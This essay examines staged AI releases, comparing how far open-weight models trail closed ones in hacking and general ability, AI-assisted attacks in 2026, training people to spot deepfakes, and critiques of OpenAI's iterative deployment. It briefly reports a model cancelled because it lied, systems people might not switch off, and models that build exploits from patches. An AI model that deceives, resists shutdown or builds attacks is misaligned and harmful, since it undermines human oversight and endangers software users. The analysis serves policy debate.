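The margin in hacking seems to have shrunk by about a third, but the evidence is limited. The 2026 figure is based on two models and a small set of simulated networks, and AISI treats the network results as the weaker evidence. The networks had no defenders, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

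Under the baseline in Commey's model, defenders need a little under five months on average to install their protection. About 81% of them would finish within eight months, the middle of AISI's older range, and 68% within five and a half months, the middle of the newer one. If defenders need two years on average, the shares are 28% and 20%. The drop is smaller for these slower defenders only because most of them would not finish within eight months either.

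In July, AISI would not predict whether open-weight models could match the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI had roughly done so. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new networks with stronger security, though neither model completed the hardest one. AISI concluded that the gap between open-weight and closed models had broadly held since July.

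Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, almost five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and seven months after the company announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI had also estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend. For attacks on networks like these, Anthropic therefore had a lead of about seven months when it restricted the model.

### Why the estimates disagree

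*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) combines results from several hacking tests into one index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores in *The Epoch Brief*. The best open-weight model in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They advise caution because some models' scores come from only a few tests.

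Other estimates cover general ability. Epoch AI uses its own index, while *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) use two indexes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

| Estimate | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
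| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different capabilities. Open-weight models trail closed models by longer in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the lag was also about seven months on a test of whether models understand photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects that reducing the gap to a single number hides which capabilities the models have.

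A model's lag also depends on the date of measurement, because it grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, then drops suddenly. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 to 93 days in a month, although the model had not changed.

The estimates even disagree about whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the general lag widened slightly. Raschka's figures for individual models show no steady decline either. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind on 1 December. It is safer to conclude that the lag is short than that it is steadily shrinking.

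These statistics also tend to understate how long a withheld capability stays scarce. Raschka starts counting when a closed model of the same ability becomes available to the public, which leaves out two months of restricted access to Mythos Preview. Ergo's 175 days run from the release of Claude Fable 5 in June, and counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview would add as many as 63 days. Raschka also points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

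As yaroslavvb explains, each of these lags measures how old a capability was when a downloadable model matched it. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, while Fable 5 scored 60. The 3.4-month lag does not predict how long it would take a downloadable model to match Fable 5.

### Long tasks and copied answers

Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than its general lag of 95 days suggested. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it in July and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test used 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The strongest closed models gained full control over what the program did in an average of 20 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

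On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining difference more to how well the models sustain a long operation and recover from setbacks than to their basic knowledge of security.

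A long task magnifies small differences in reliability. Suppose each of the 32 steps is equally hard and a single failure ends the attack. A model that gets each step right 98.5% of the time completes the attack in 62% of attempts, while a model with 93% reliability per step completes it in only 10%. The wider lag on long tasks is real, but a modest improvement in per-step reliability can remove most of it. Moonshot's next model was comparable to Mythos 5 on three different networks less than four months later.

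Rivals may also catch up by copying. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model, which means training its own model on the answers Anthropic's gives. The Decoder suggested that this might explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 is weak at building exploits, since Anthropic's safeguards block most answers about exploits and Moonshot could learn only from the answers it received. If the accusation is true, a developer can extend its lead in one subject by blocking answers about it, or in every subject by withholding the whole model.

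### The cost of running a model and the cost of training one

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Mythos Preview's search for the old OpenBSD flaw cost under $20,000. If the same rate applied to that kind of work, the search would cost about $1,500 after one year and $120 after two.

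The price falls much faster for some tasks than for others. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate by Cottier and others that it falls 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites Erol and others, who found that the price fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold a year on a harder set. At the 3.23-fold rate, the $100 task would still cost $31 after one year and $9.60 after two.

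AISI also found large savings in hacking. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. The saving was smaller with GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. Both comparisons use the developers' advertised prices and exclude tasks that either model ever failed, so the hardest work may not have fallen as much in price.

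These figures are for running a model that already exists. The cost of training one has fallen more slowly, at least for GPT-2. In 2019, Salesforce's researchers put the cost of training the original at $250,000. Karpathy matched the model for under $100 in early 2026, a roughly threefold fall in cost each year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train now would still cost more than $1 million in four years.

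Training costs limit how many organisations can supply a capability, and running costs limit who can use it and how often. A criminal gang can't afford to train a frontier model, but it doesn't need to if a company publishes the weights of a similar one. Publication widens access all at once, and falling running costs then widen it further. If no company publishes such a model, low running costs do little to help an attacker, who still has to get past a developer's safeguards.

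Hardware is a further obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Forkast (2026). Even stored compactly, at half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, more than 40 times the memory of a top gaming graphics card, so most people could not run it at home. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that, on several tests of general ability, models small enough for a single consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance from a year or less earlier.

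That gives defenders extra time against an amateur who uses only a home computer. Anyone else can rent the chips or pay a hosting company that runs the model.

### Models that people have already downloaded

A model's published weights stay the same, but people keep finding new ways to use them. Volunteers retrained OpenAI's filtered image generator GLIDE on many more pictures, and others adapted Stable Diffusion to imitate particular people. Toner worries about the same thing happening with hacking. A capability score from the day of release is closer to a minimum than a maximum, because later users may run the model with better software or for longer.

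New information can help attackers as much as new tools can. Mozilla publishes the repaired code for its Firefox browser before the updated program reaches users, and anyone who reads the repair can work out what was wrong. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could take advantage of that delay. The model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. In at least one case, an attacker could copy files from a user's computer if the user just visited a web page.

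In April, Mythos Preview had built exploits from published patches while Anthropic was withholding it from the public. By October, a model that anyone could download was doing similar work. The tests were different, so the comparison is rough, but the gap of about six months is close to the other estimates for hacking.

### When the weaker version is good enough

A better model can make fake pictures only so much more convincing, because people already struggle to tell them from real ones. Emberson and Das (2026), in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, report that American adults recognised images from early versions of Midjourney about 71% of the time, but those from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

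A smaller study got the same result. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people played 233 rounds of an online game, sorting 20 pictures per round into real and generated, and were right 54% of the time. The researchers had picked the Midjourney images carefully, which makes the test harder but also more realistic, since a forger would choose the best pictures too.

People did somewhat better in a much larger quiz run by Microsoft. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 people and found that 62% were correct. PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025) reports accuracy of 65% for human faces and 59% for landscapes.

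The most deceptive pictures in the quiz came from generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator. People misjudged 55% of them, which is worse than guessing. A forger who needed a picture of a nonexistent person therefore did not have to wait for the newest model. *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces* (Macdonald, 2026) describes a study in which training nearly doubled people's accuracy with AI-generated faces.

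People struggled to recognise generated text much earlier than generated speech or video. In 2019, readers found selected GPT-2 stories about as credible as real news articles, and online workers in a study by Ippolito and others did no better than chance at recognising GPT-2's writing. By 2024, Microsoft's speech model VALL-E 2 outscored real recordings in Microsoft's own tests, and Biometric Update judged that most casual viewers would never question many of the videos made by the company's VASA-1.

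Once people do little better than chance at spotting fakes, making the output slightly worse hardly protects them. Suppose half the pictures they see are fake, and they call a picture fake only when they notice a flaw. Then 71% accuracy means they notice flaws in 42% of the fakes, and 54% accuracy means they notice flaws in 8%.

Suppose a developer releases a weaker version with twice as many noticeable flaws, so that people catch 16% of the fakes. Their accuracy rises from 54% to 58%, and 84% of the fakes still get through. A forger who checks the pictures first and throws away the bad ones would have to make about 119 pictures instead of 109 to get 100 usable fakes, which takes a few more minutes.

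Lowering fidelity would protect viewers only if the developer went back to output that most people recognise as fake, and few customers would pay for that. A smaller cut in quality may still help an expert or a detection program that examines the file. A block on pictures of real people does not depend on whether anyone can see a flaw.

Something similar can happen with hacking, where attackers only need a model that is good enough for the job. Without its safeguards, Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 soon outperformed the restricted Mythos 5.1.

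### What happened as the capabilities spread

Strong open-weight models seemed to change little at first. In early autumn 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos Preview. He considered GLM-5.3 the open-weight model that had reached Mythos Preview's level. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, there was little public evidence of new harm.

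Lambert returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), published at the end of October after developers of widely used software had disclosed a wave of critical flaws. Lambert largely stands by the earlier argument but admits to being nervous about it, and now predicts an expensive period of turbulence for the software industry, for which "fine" may not be the right word. Lambert stresses that an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, for instance, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

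In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The attacks used no new methods but were faster, cheaper and more persistent, and the centre said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

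Some of the clearest numbers come from Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the October rate was more than eight times as high. Observers think many of the breaches involved AI, but the count does not show how many, and companies may also have become quicker to notice and report break-ins.

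The rise in attacks came soon after GLM-5.3 became available, which suggests that open-weight models contributed to it. Resold access also contributed, and that depends on companies failing to control who uses their closed models. If the attacks were old methods at a lower price, falling running costs may explain more of the increase than any one new capability. Restricting the most advanced model does little to prevent attacks that a cheaper model can carry out.

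Open-weight models are also available to defenders who are excluded from a restricted release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* mentions that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a break-in. One critic of open release replied that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. The hospital may still be better off with the model, but only if it has someone to run it.

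By mid-November 2026, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Reassuringly, attackers had exploited about 1.4% of them, much the same share as before, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026).

But a stable share of a much larger total still means more exploited flaws. At 1.4%, attackers have exploited about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with at most 700 the year before. The 2026 figure may also rise, because attackers have had only a few weeks to exploit the newest flaws.

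## Whether people and institutions use the time to adapt

A margin of four to seven months helps only if people and institutions adapt before it runs out. To learn to recognise forgeries, readers need practice on fakes that resemble the ones to come. A bank only has to believe the warning and change how it identifies callers. Programmers repairing flaws benefit most from the strong model itself, which is why Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to defenders first. A weak public version therefore mainly serves readers, viewers and listeners, and the evidence on how much they learn from it is mixed.

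### A bank and a cloned voice

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes five steps that lead to harm. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. A staged release slows the spread. Adaptation works on the last three steps. Society can avoid harmful uses by making them harder or riskier, defend against those that still happen, and remedy the damage from those that succeed.

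The scheme applies to a bank whose customers move money by phone. If a criminal calls using a clone of a customer's voice, the initial harm can be defined as the bank accepting the caller as the customer.

- Avoid: the bank guards customers' phone numbers and account details, and helps the police to prosecute the fraudsters it catches.
- Defend: it stops treating a voice as proof of identity, and calls back on the number it has on file.
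- Remedy: it holds large transfers for a day so that the real customer can cancel them, and refunds people who still lose money.

Some invented numbers show how these measures combine. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a month, a tenth of them succeed and each success costs $5,000, the monthly loss is $500,000. If avoidance cuts the attempts to 800, calling back cuts the success rate to 1% and the one-day hold halves the loss per success, the monthly loss falls to $20,000.

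A better cloning tool could double the original loss, but it would hardly change the second figure, because calling back works however convincing the caller sounds. The bank therefore doesn't need to hear crude clones first. OpenAI's 2024 request to banks gave them all the information they needed to make this change.

### Teaching people to recognise fakes

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons on spotting AI-generated pictures. The 1,200 American participants, most of whom received one of the lessons, each sorted five real pictures and ten AI-generated ones. People without a lesson recognised 61% of the fakes. Written tips about common errors, such as merged fingers or impossible shadows, raised that to 69%, and the same tips with example pictures raised it to 74%. A game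 and an explanation of how image generators work made no significant difference.

Practice alone did not help either. One group judged ten pictures and learned after each whether they had been right, but not why. They then recognised 60% of the fakes. Of the five lessons, this one most resembles a staged release, which shows the public examples without instruction. Ten pictures is very little practice, but players of the longer online game in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* also improved little over repeated attempts.

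The benefit of the better lessons had faded two weeks later. People who had seen the tips with pictures recognised 68% of new fakes, compared with 64% in the control group, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. With only about 130 people left in each group, the test could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

The effects of longer training may last better. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave 524 people a short video about faults in AI-generated faces, followed by practice questions with explanations. When 342 of them returned five months later, their accuracy had not fallen significantly. The experiment had no untrained group, so some of the original improvement may have come from taking the test twice.

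Professionals can also get better at telling real images from AI-generated ones. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, tested 32 US intelligence analysts before and after a 30-minute talk. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72% (95% interval 3 to 15 points). Half the analysts saw one set of pictures first and half saw the other, so a difference in difficulty between the sets could not explain the gain.

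Other results are much weaker. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025) tested 184 people, and the trained group did only 2.8 points better than the untrained one. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025), ordinary people recognised 31% of fake faces without training, while a separate group recognised 51% after five minutes of training. Even the trained group could not tell real faces from fake ones better than chance.

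The choice of pictures explains some of this disagreement. Gray and Guo both used faces from the generator StyleGAN3, but Gray and colleagues left out faces with hats or glasses and allowed ten seconds per face. Guo and colleagues found mismatched lenses or frames in more than half of the StyleGAN3 faces with glasses, and a forger would also leave out such pictures.

### Does practice on crude fakes help with better ones?

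A low-fidelity release prepares viewers only if what they learn from it still works on the full version. None of these experiments trained people on a crude generator and then tested them on a better one. Guo's experiment comes closest, because it compared general training on five generators with training on only the generator people would be tested on. The table gives the share of single pictures, real and fake, that people judged correctly before and after training.

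| Generator | General training | Training on that generator |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 57% → 68% | 58% → 68% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65% → 72% | 65% → 79% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 73% → 77% | 70% → 83% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88% → 81% | 89% → 97% |
| GPT-5's image generator (2025) | 75% → 76% | 82% → 94% |

Untrained people were worst at spotting pictures from StyleGAN2, the oldest generator. This is good news for viewers, but it complicates the case for staged release, which assumes that later versions are harder to spot and that practice on earlier ones helps.

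General training did not help people spot GPT-5's images and made them worse at spotting Stable Diffusion's, although it covered both generators. Practice on older generators alone would probably have helped even less, because the faults had changed. Mismatched earrings were common in StyleGAN2's faces but absent from GPT-5's, which more often looked too perfect, so checking earrings would not have helped people identify GPT-5's faces.

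*Can You Trust What You See?*, a 2026 paper on synthetic legal evidence, cites work by Högemann and others in which people recognised substantially fewer images as AI-generated when they came from more advanced models. Gray and colleagues expect training to help people less as visible faults disappear.

Text offers the best evidence that skill can carry over. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid people to read articles and explain whether a human or an AI had written them. Four people who rarely or never used AI for writing did little better than chance. Without any training, five frequent users caught 93% of the articles by OpenAI's GPT-4o and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

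The researchers then tried o1-pro, a new type of OpenAI model that none of the five had encountered. Four of them still caught at least 90% of its articles. The fifth, who had relied too much on signs of informality, caught 17%.

So months of ordinary use may teach people more than a brief lesson about faults. This favours letting the public use a weaker model over showing them a few samples from a strong one. But GPT-4o was not a weak model, and Russell and colleagues had looked for people who resembled their first successful reader. They also paid these people to study each article, and few people read social media posts that closely. Most people never used GPT-2 for writing in 2019, so its four-stage release gave few readers this kind of practice.

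Software may eventually do more of the work of detecting fakes. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports tests in which Claude Fable 5 recognised every fake from two 2025 generators. Other models did much worse, and newer or more expensive ones were not reliably better.

### When suspicion spreads to genuine material

OpenAI hoped in 2019 that people would become more sceptical of what they read. This helps only if their scepticism increases more for fakes than for genuine material, and training often doesn't achieve that. In Rehman's study, the trained group rejected more real faces than the untrained group. In Geissler's experiment, people who saw the tips with pictures accepted 80% of real pictures, compared with 84% in the control group. The researchers concluded that the lessons had not made people more suspicious,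 but their statistical tests were inconclusive.

Even a small loss of trust matters when fakes are rare. If the four-point drop is real, someone who sees 1,000 pictures, 20 of them fake, would catch about three more fakes after the lesson but wrongly reject 39 more genuine pictures. The intelligence analysts were an exception. Most of their gain came from recognising genuine pictures, where their accuracy rose by 14 points, perhaps because their instructor warned them against relying on any single clue.

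General warnings have a worse record than training. In two survey experiments reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) told some people about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warning did not help people spot manipulated videos, but it made them more likely to call real ones fake. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, participants were told that at least one of five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked out the fake and nothing else, about the share expected from choosing one video at random.

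A warning about a particular video works better, but it does not remove all of the video's influence. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports three experiments in which people watched a fake video of someone confessing to wrongdoing. A notice that this video was a deepfake weakened its effect, but the confession still influenced people who said they believed the notice. A general warning about deepfakes did not make people more likely to think the video was fake, yet they judged the person less guilty. A general warning could presumably also help someone whose confession was real.

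Politicians can benefit from this doubt by dismissing true reports as fake, and researchers call that benefit the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes, this election year*, describe their five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Falsely calling a report fake helped politicians win back public support after a scandal when the report was written, but largely failed when it was on video. Convincing fake videos could weaken the protection that real footage now gives.

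Party loyalty makes the tactic easier. Barari, Lucas and Munger ran two experiments with 5,724 people in 2020 for *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*. Deepfakes of politicians were about as credible as the same false stories in text or audio. People often mistook a genuine video for a deepfake when it showed a scandal in their own party. Telling such people that videos can be faked gives them a respectable reason to reject a video they already wanted to disbelieve.

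### How long institutions take

An institution can avoid much of this trouble by checking the facts directly instead of examining pictures. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in England, somebody posted an AI-generated image of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Kamali and colleagues report that Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, delaying 32 services. An inspection works however convincing the fake is, but a prankster can force repeated inspections and delays.

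Changing a procedure across a whole country takes much longer. The table compares five changes, with time counted from the first clear warning or the start of the work.

| Change | Start | Later position | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on AI voices in robocalls | Fake Biden calls, January 2024 | In force in February 2024 | Under 3 weeks |
| New York City schools' rules on ChatGPT | ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | Ban in January 2023, dropped in May | 6 months |
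| Banks giving up voice identification | Journalist's test at Lloyds, February 2023 | Unfinished in July 2025 | Over 2 years |
| Labels showing where media came from | Founding of C2PA, February 2021 | Unfinished in September 2024 | Over 3 years |
| US screening of DNA orders | First federal guidance, October 2010 | Unfinished in July 2026 | Over 15 years |

Only the first two fit within the months that a restriction usually provides. The telephone regulator could act quickly because it only had to apply an existing law, and New York's schools could block a website in a day. Neither had to replace equipment or wait for other organisations.

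Schools and universities took longer to change how they assess students than to write rules about ChatGPT. One sign of this change in the United States is the return of handwritten exams. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that sales of blank exam booklets at the University of California, Berkeley, student store had risen 80% in two academic years. OpenAI had not staged ChatGPT's release to give universities time to adapt, and they made much of this change after students had started using it.

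Labels that record an image's origin are slow to spread because a camera or image generator has to attach them, editing programs have to preserve them, and websites have to display them. In Kasra (2024), *Insights from the Visual Generative AI and Propaganda Convening*, the policy researcher Bilva Chandra describes adoption as "slowly increasing" and lists unsolved problems in making the systems work together. Chandra also points out that a label does little for the victim of a fake intimate picture, who is harmed even if everyone knows the picture is fake.

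DNA screening is the most worrying case. Companies that make DNA to order screen by checking each order for dangerous sequences and each customer for a legitimate purpose. The US guidance of 2010 was voluntary. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, starting in 2025, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days. In July 2026, Leicht and Phillips-Robins still listed screening among the steps that governments might need to take.

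Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons known remedies go unused: the people who must act don't all understand the problem, they lack money or staff, or they depend on other countries. A few more months can help more of them understand the problem, but they do little for an organisation with no budget for the work.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Technical repair can be much faster. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, published emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

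News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to build an exploit before websites could install the fix. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. This cut off ordinary visitors, but in Bernardi's terms it was a defence because it gave criminals less to attack rather than stopping them from trying.

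By 26 October, five days after the fixes, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. Defenders seem to have avoided widespread attacks, although a quiet break-in may take months to discover. Nobody can say how much the patches contributed and how much the closures did.

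A head start of several months is more than enough to repair a known flaw when a project has capable maintainers and attentive users, but most software has neither. The open-source maintainers in Anthropic's scan patched about three flaws a day while reports piled up, and a hospital cannot shut down its systems for a week while it waits for a fix. A longer restriction helps these slower defenders only if they also get people to do the repairs.

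### Resilience, and defences that take years

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, think governments should focus on helping such defenders. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they favor resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, over restrictions on what AI companies may release. The essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who believes AI's unexpected dangers justify extraordinary government action.

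Kapoor and Narayanan, like Toner, compare AI with nuclear weapons and stress that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium for governments to control. They estimate that restrictions keep a capability from the public for a few months at most. A government that wanted more time would have to restrict open-weight models and then access to hosted ones. A single discovery that made training cheaper could still make these restrictions ineffective, and society would be worse off if it had neglected its other defences in the meantime.

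Kapoor and Narayanan prefer the way people made the internet safer, with rewards for reporting flaws, better browsers, faster patching and automated testing tools such as fuzzers. They admit that in the early years 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They also accept that voluntary testing before a release could give defenders useful time. They object to restriction as the main defence, so a short head start like Project Glasswing is compatible with their view, though they call it insufficient on its own.

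Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have so far invested little in resilience. It needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a company with one order. The slow changes in the table above support this point. A reader can agree that resilience is the better policy and still doubt that governments will build it in time.

That doubt matters most in biology, where defences take much longer to prepare than a software patch. Leicht and Phillips-Robins consider near-perfect protection against new diseases almost impossible, and argue that governments must start preparing before a dangerous model appears.

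Suppose a biological defence takes three years to build, and an open-weight model gains a dangerous skill six months after a closed one. If work on the defence begins when the closed model appears, and its developer withholds the skill for those six months, people are exposed for 30 months instead of 36. If a forecast leads people to begin work two years earlier, and the developer still withholds the skill, they are exposed for six months. The early start shortens exposure much more than the restriction does, but the restriction may still be worth having because a single month of exposure could be disastrous.

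Kapoor and Narayanan answer that knowledge is only part of a biological attack. An attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical laboratory skill, and governments can act on those now. They suggest screening DNA orders, tracking access to dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. Biology therefore has some of the physical bottleneck that Kapoor and Narayanan find missing in AI. Screening DNA orders would keep working after a dangerous model had spread, and a government could introduce it long before stockpiling a vaccine against an unknown disease.

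## Whether the same reasoning holds for much more powerful models

OpenAI plans to introduce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people, much as it introduced chatbots and image generators. Under a policy it calls iterative deployment, it releases successive systems and applies what it learns from each to the next. Critics doubt that developers can keep learning from mistakes this way. A mistake with GPT-2 might have led to more fake reviews, but one with a system that can design a virus, or that people can no longer switch off, might be impossible to repair.

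### OpenAI's case for moving in steps

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes are fairly low. Most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so OpenAI preferred fast feedback from real use to detailed planning. It hoped that releasing weaker systems first would minimise situations in which society has only "one shot to get it right".

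Even then, OpenAI wrote that the balance between the benefits and dangers of releasing systems could shift, and that it would change its plans significantly if that happened. It also thought leading developers might someday need independent review before training a system, or an agreement to limit how fast they increased their computing power.

Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) put more weight on what the developer learns. The company had once expected a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. Developers could then prepare only by practicing on weak systems with exaggerated caution, which is how OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous, developers can learn how to make the next system safe by studying the current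 one in use, so releasing systems helps safety.

OpenAI also said that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might test the model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release the model's outputs while keeping the model itself private. It took the second option 16 months later, when it gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved customers.

Iterative deployment works only if society has enough time to adapt between systems and each system is similar enough to the next for its lessons to carry over. Continuous progress does not guarantee either condition.

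### Continuous progress can still be fast

MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025), which gives its author's views and not the institute's, points out that forecasters use "continuous" in a narrow sense. Progress is continuous if new results fit the trend that people would have drawn from past data, even if that trend is very steep. OpenAI itself expected AGI to start transforming the world within a few years and to change it more than it has changed since the 1500s, and knowing that such a change is coming does not make it manageable.

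Recent data support this concern. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training. The evaluation group METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A developer that had planned its safety work around the older trend would have had far less time than it expected.

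Mowshowitz (2025), in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, also objected that even if AI improves steadily, it can reach a point where existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. Mowshowitz named GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 among the systems that had already felt like sudden changes, and expected the most important changes to come later.

OpenAI partly anticipated that the same reasoning might not hold for much more powerful models. It called lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive and promised to test each new one. Whether the reasoning holds depends on whether safeguards weaken gradually enough for someone to notice in time. A smooth trend in test scores does not show this, because the scores measure what a model can do, not how well people can control it.

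### Why not wait longer between releases?

Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, agreed that gradual change is better and asked why OpenAI wasn't moving more gradually. He argued that a developer that wanted society to adjust would release one system, wait until people had adapted and safety researchers had learned all they could from it, and then release the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 soon afterwards. Alexander thought nobody believed society had even partly adapted to any of them.

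The pace of releases was no slower in 2026. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, reported that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more GPT-6 models later that month, with GPT-6.1 Astra due in October. If people need nine months to adapt to a system and a new one arrives every three months, the fourth comes out just as they finish adapting to the first.

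Alexander also worked out the best replies he could imagine OpenAI making. One is that safety researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones, so a careful developer should build up a lead over its competitors now and use it to slow down just before AI becomes dangerous. Another is that if researchers find all the efficient methods early, later progress will depend on buying more chips, which is slow and easy to see. Otherwise, an advanced AI might find those methods itself and improve very suddenly.

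The last reply is that a frightening but limited accident could unite governments and companies behind safety, and that moving faster now might leave more time between that accident and a catastrophe.

All of these replies involve giving up time now in the hope of having more later, when it should be more valuable. Alexander doubted this would work. Rivals had matched OpenAI's language models and image generators within months, so the race had sped everyone up without giving anyone a lasting lead. Safety researchers told him they already had plenty to study. The plan also depended on companies becoming cautious just when their products were most profitable.

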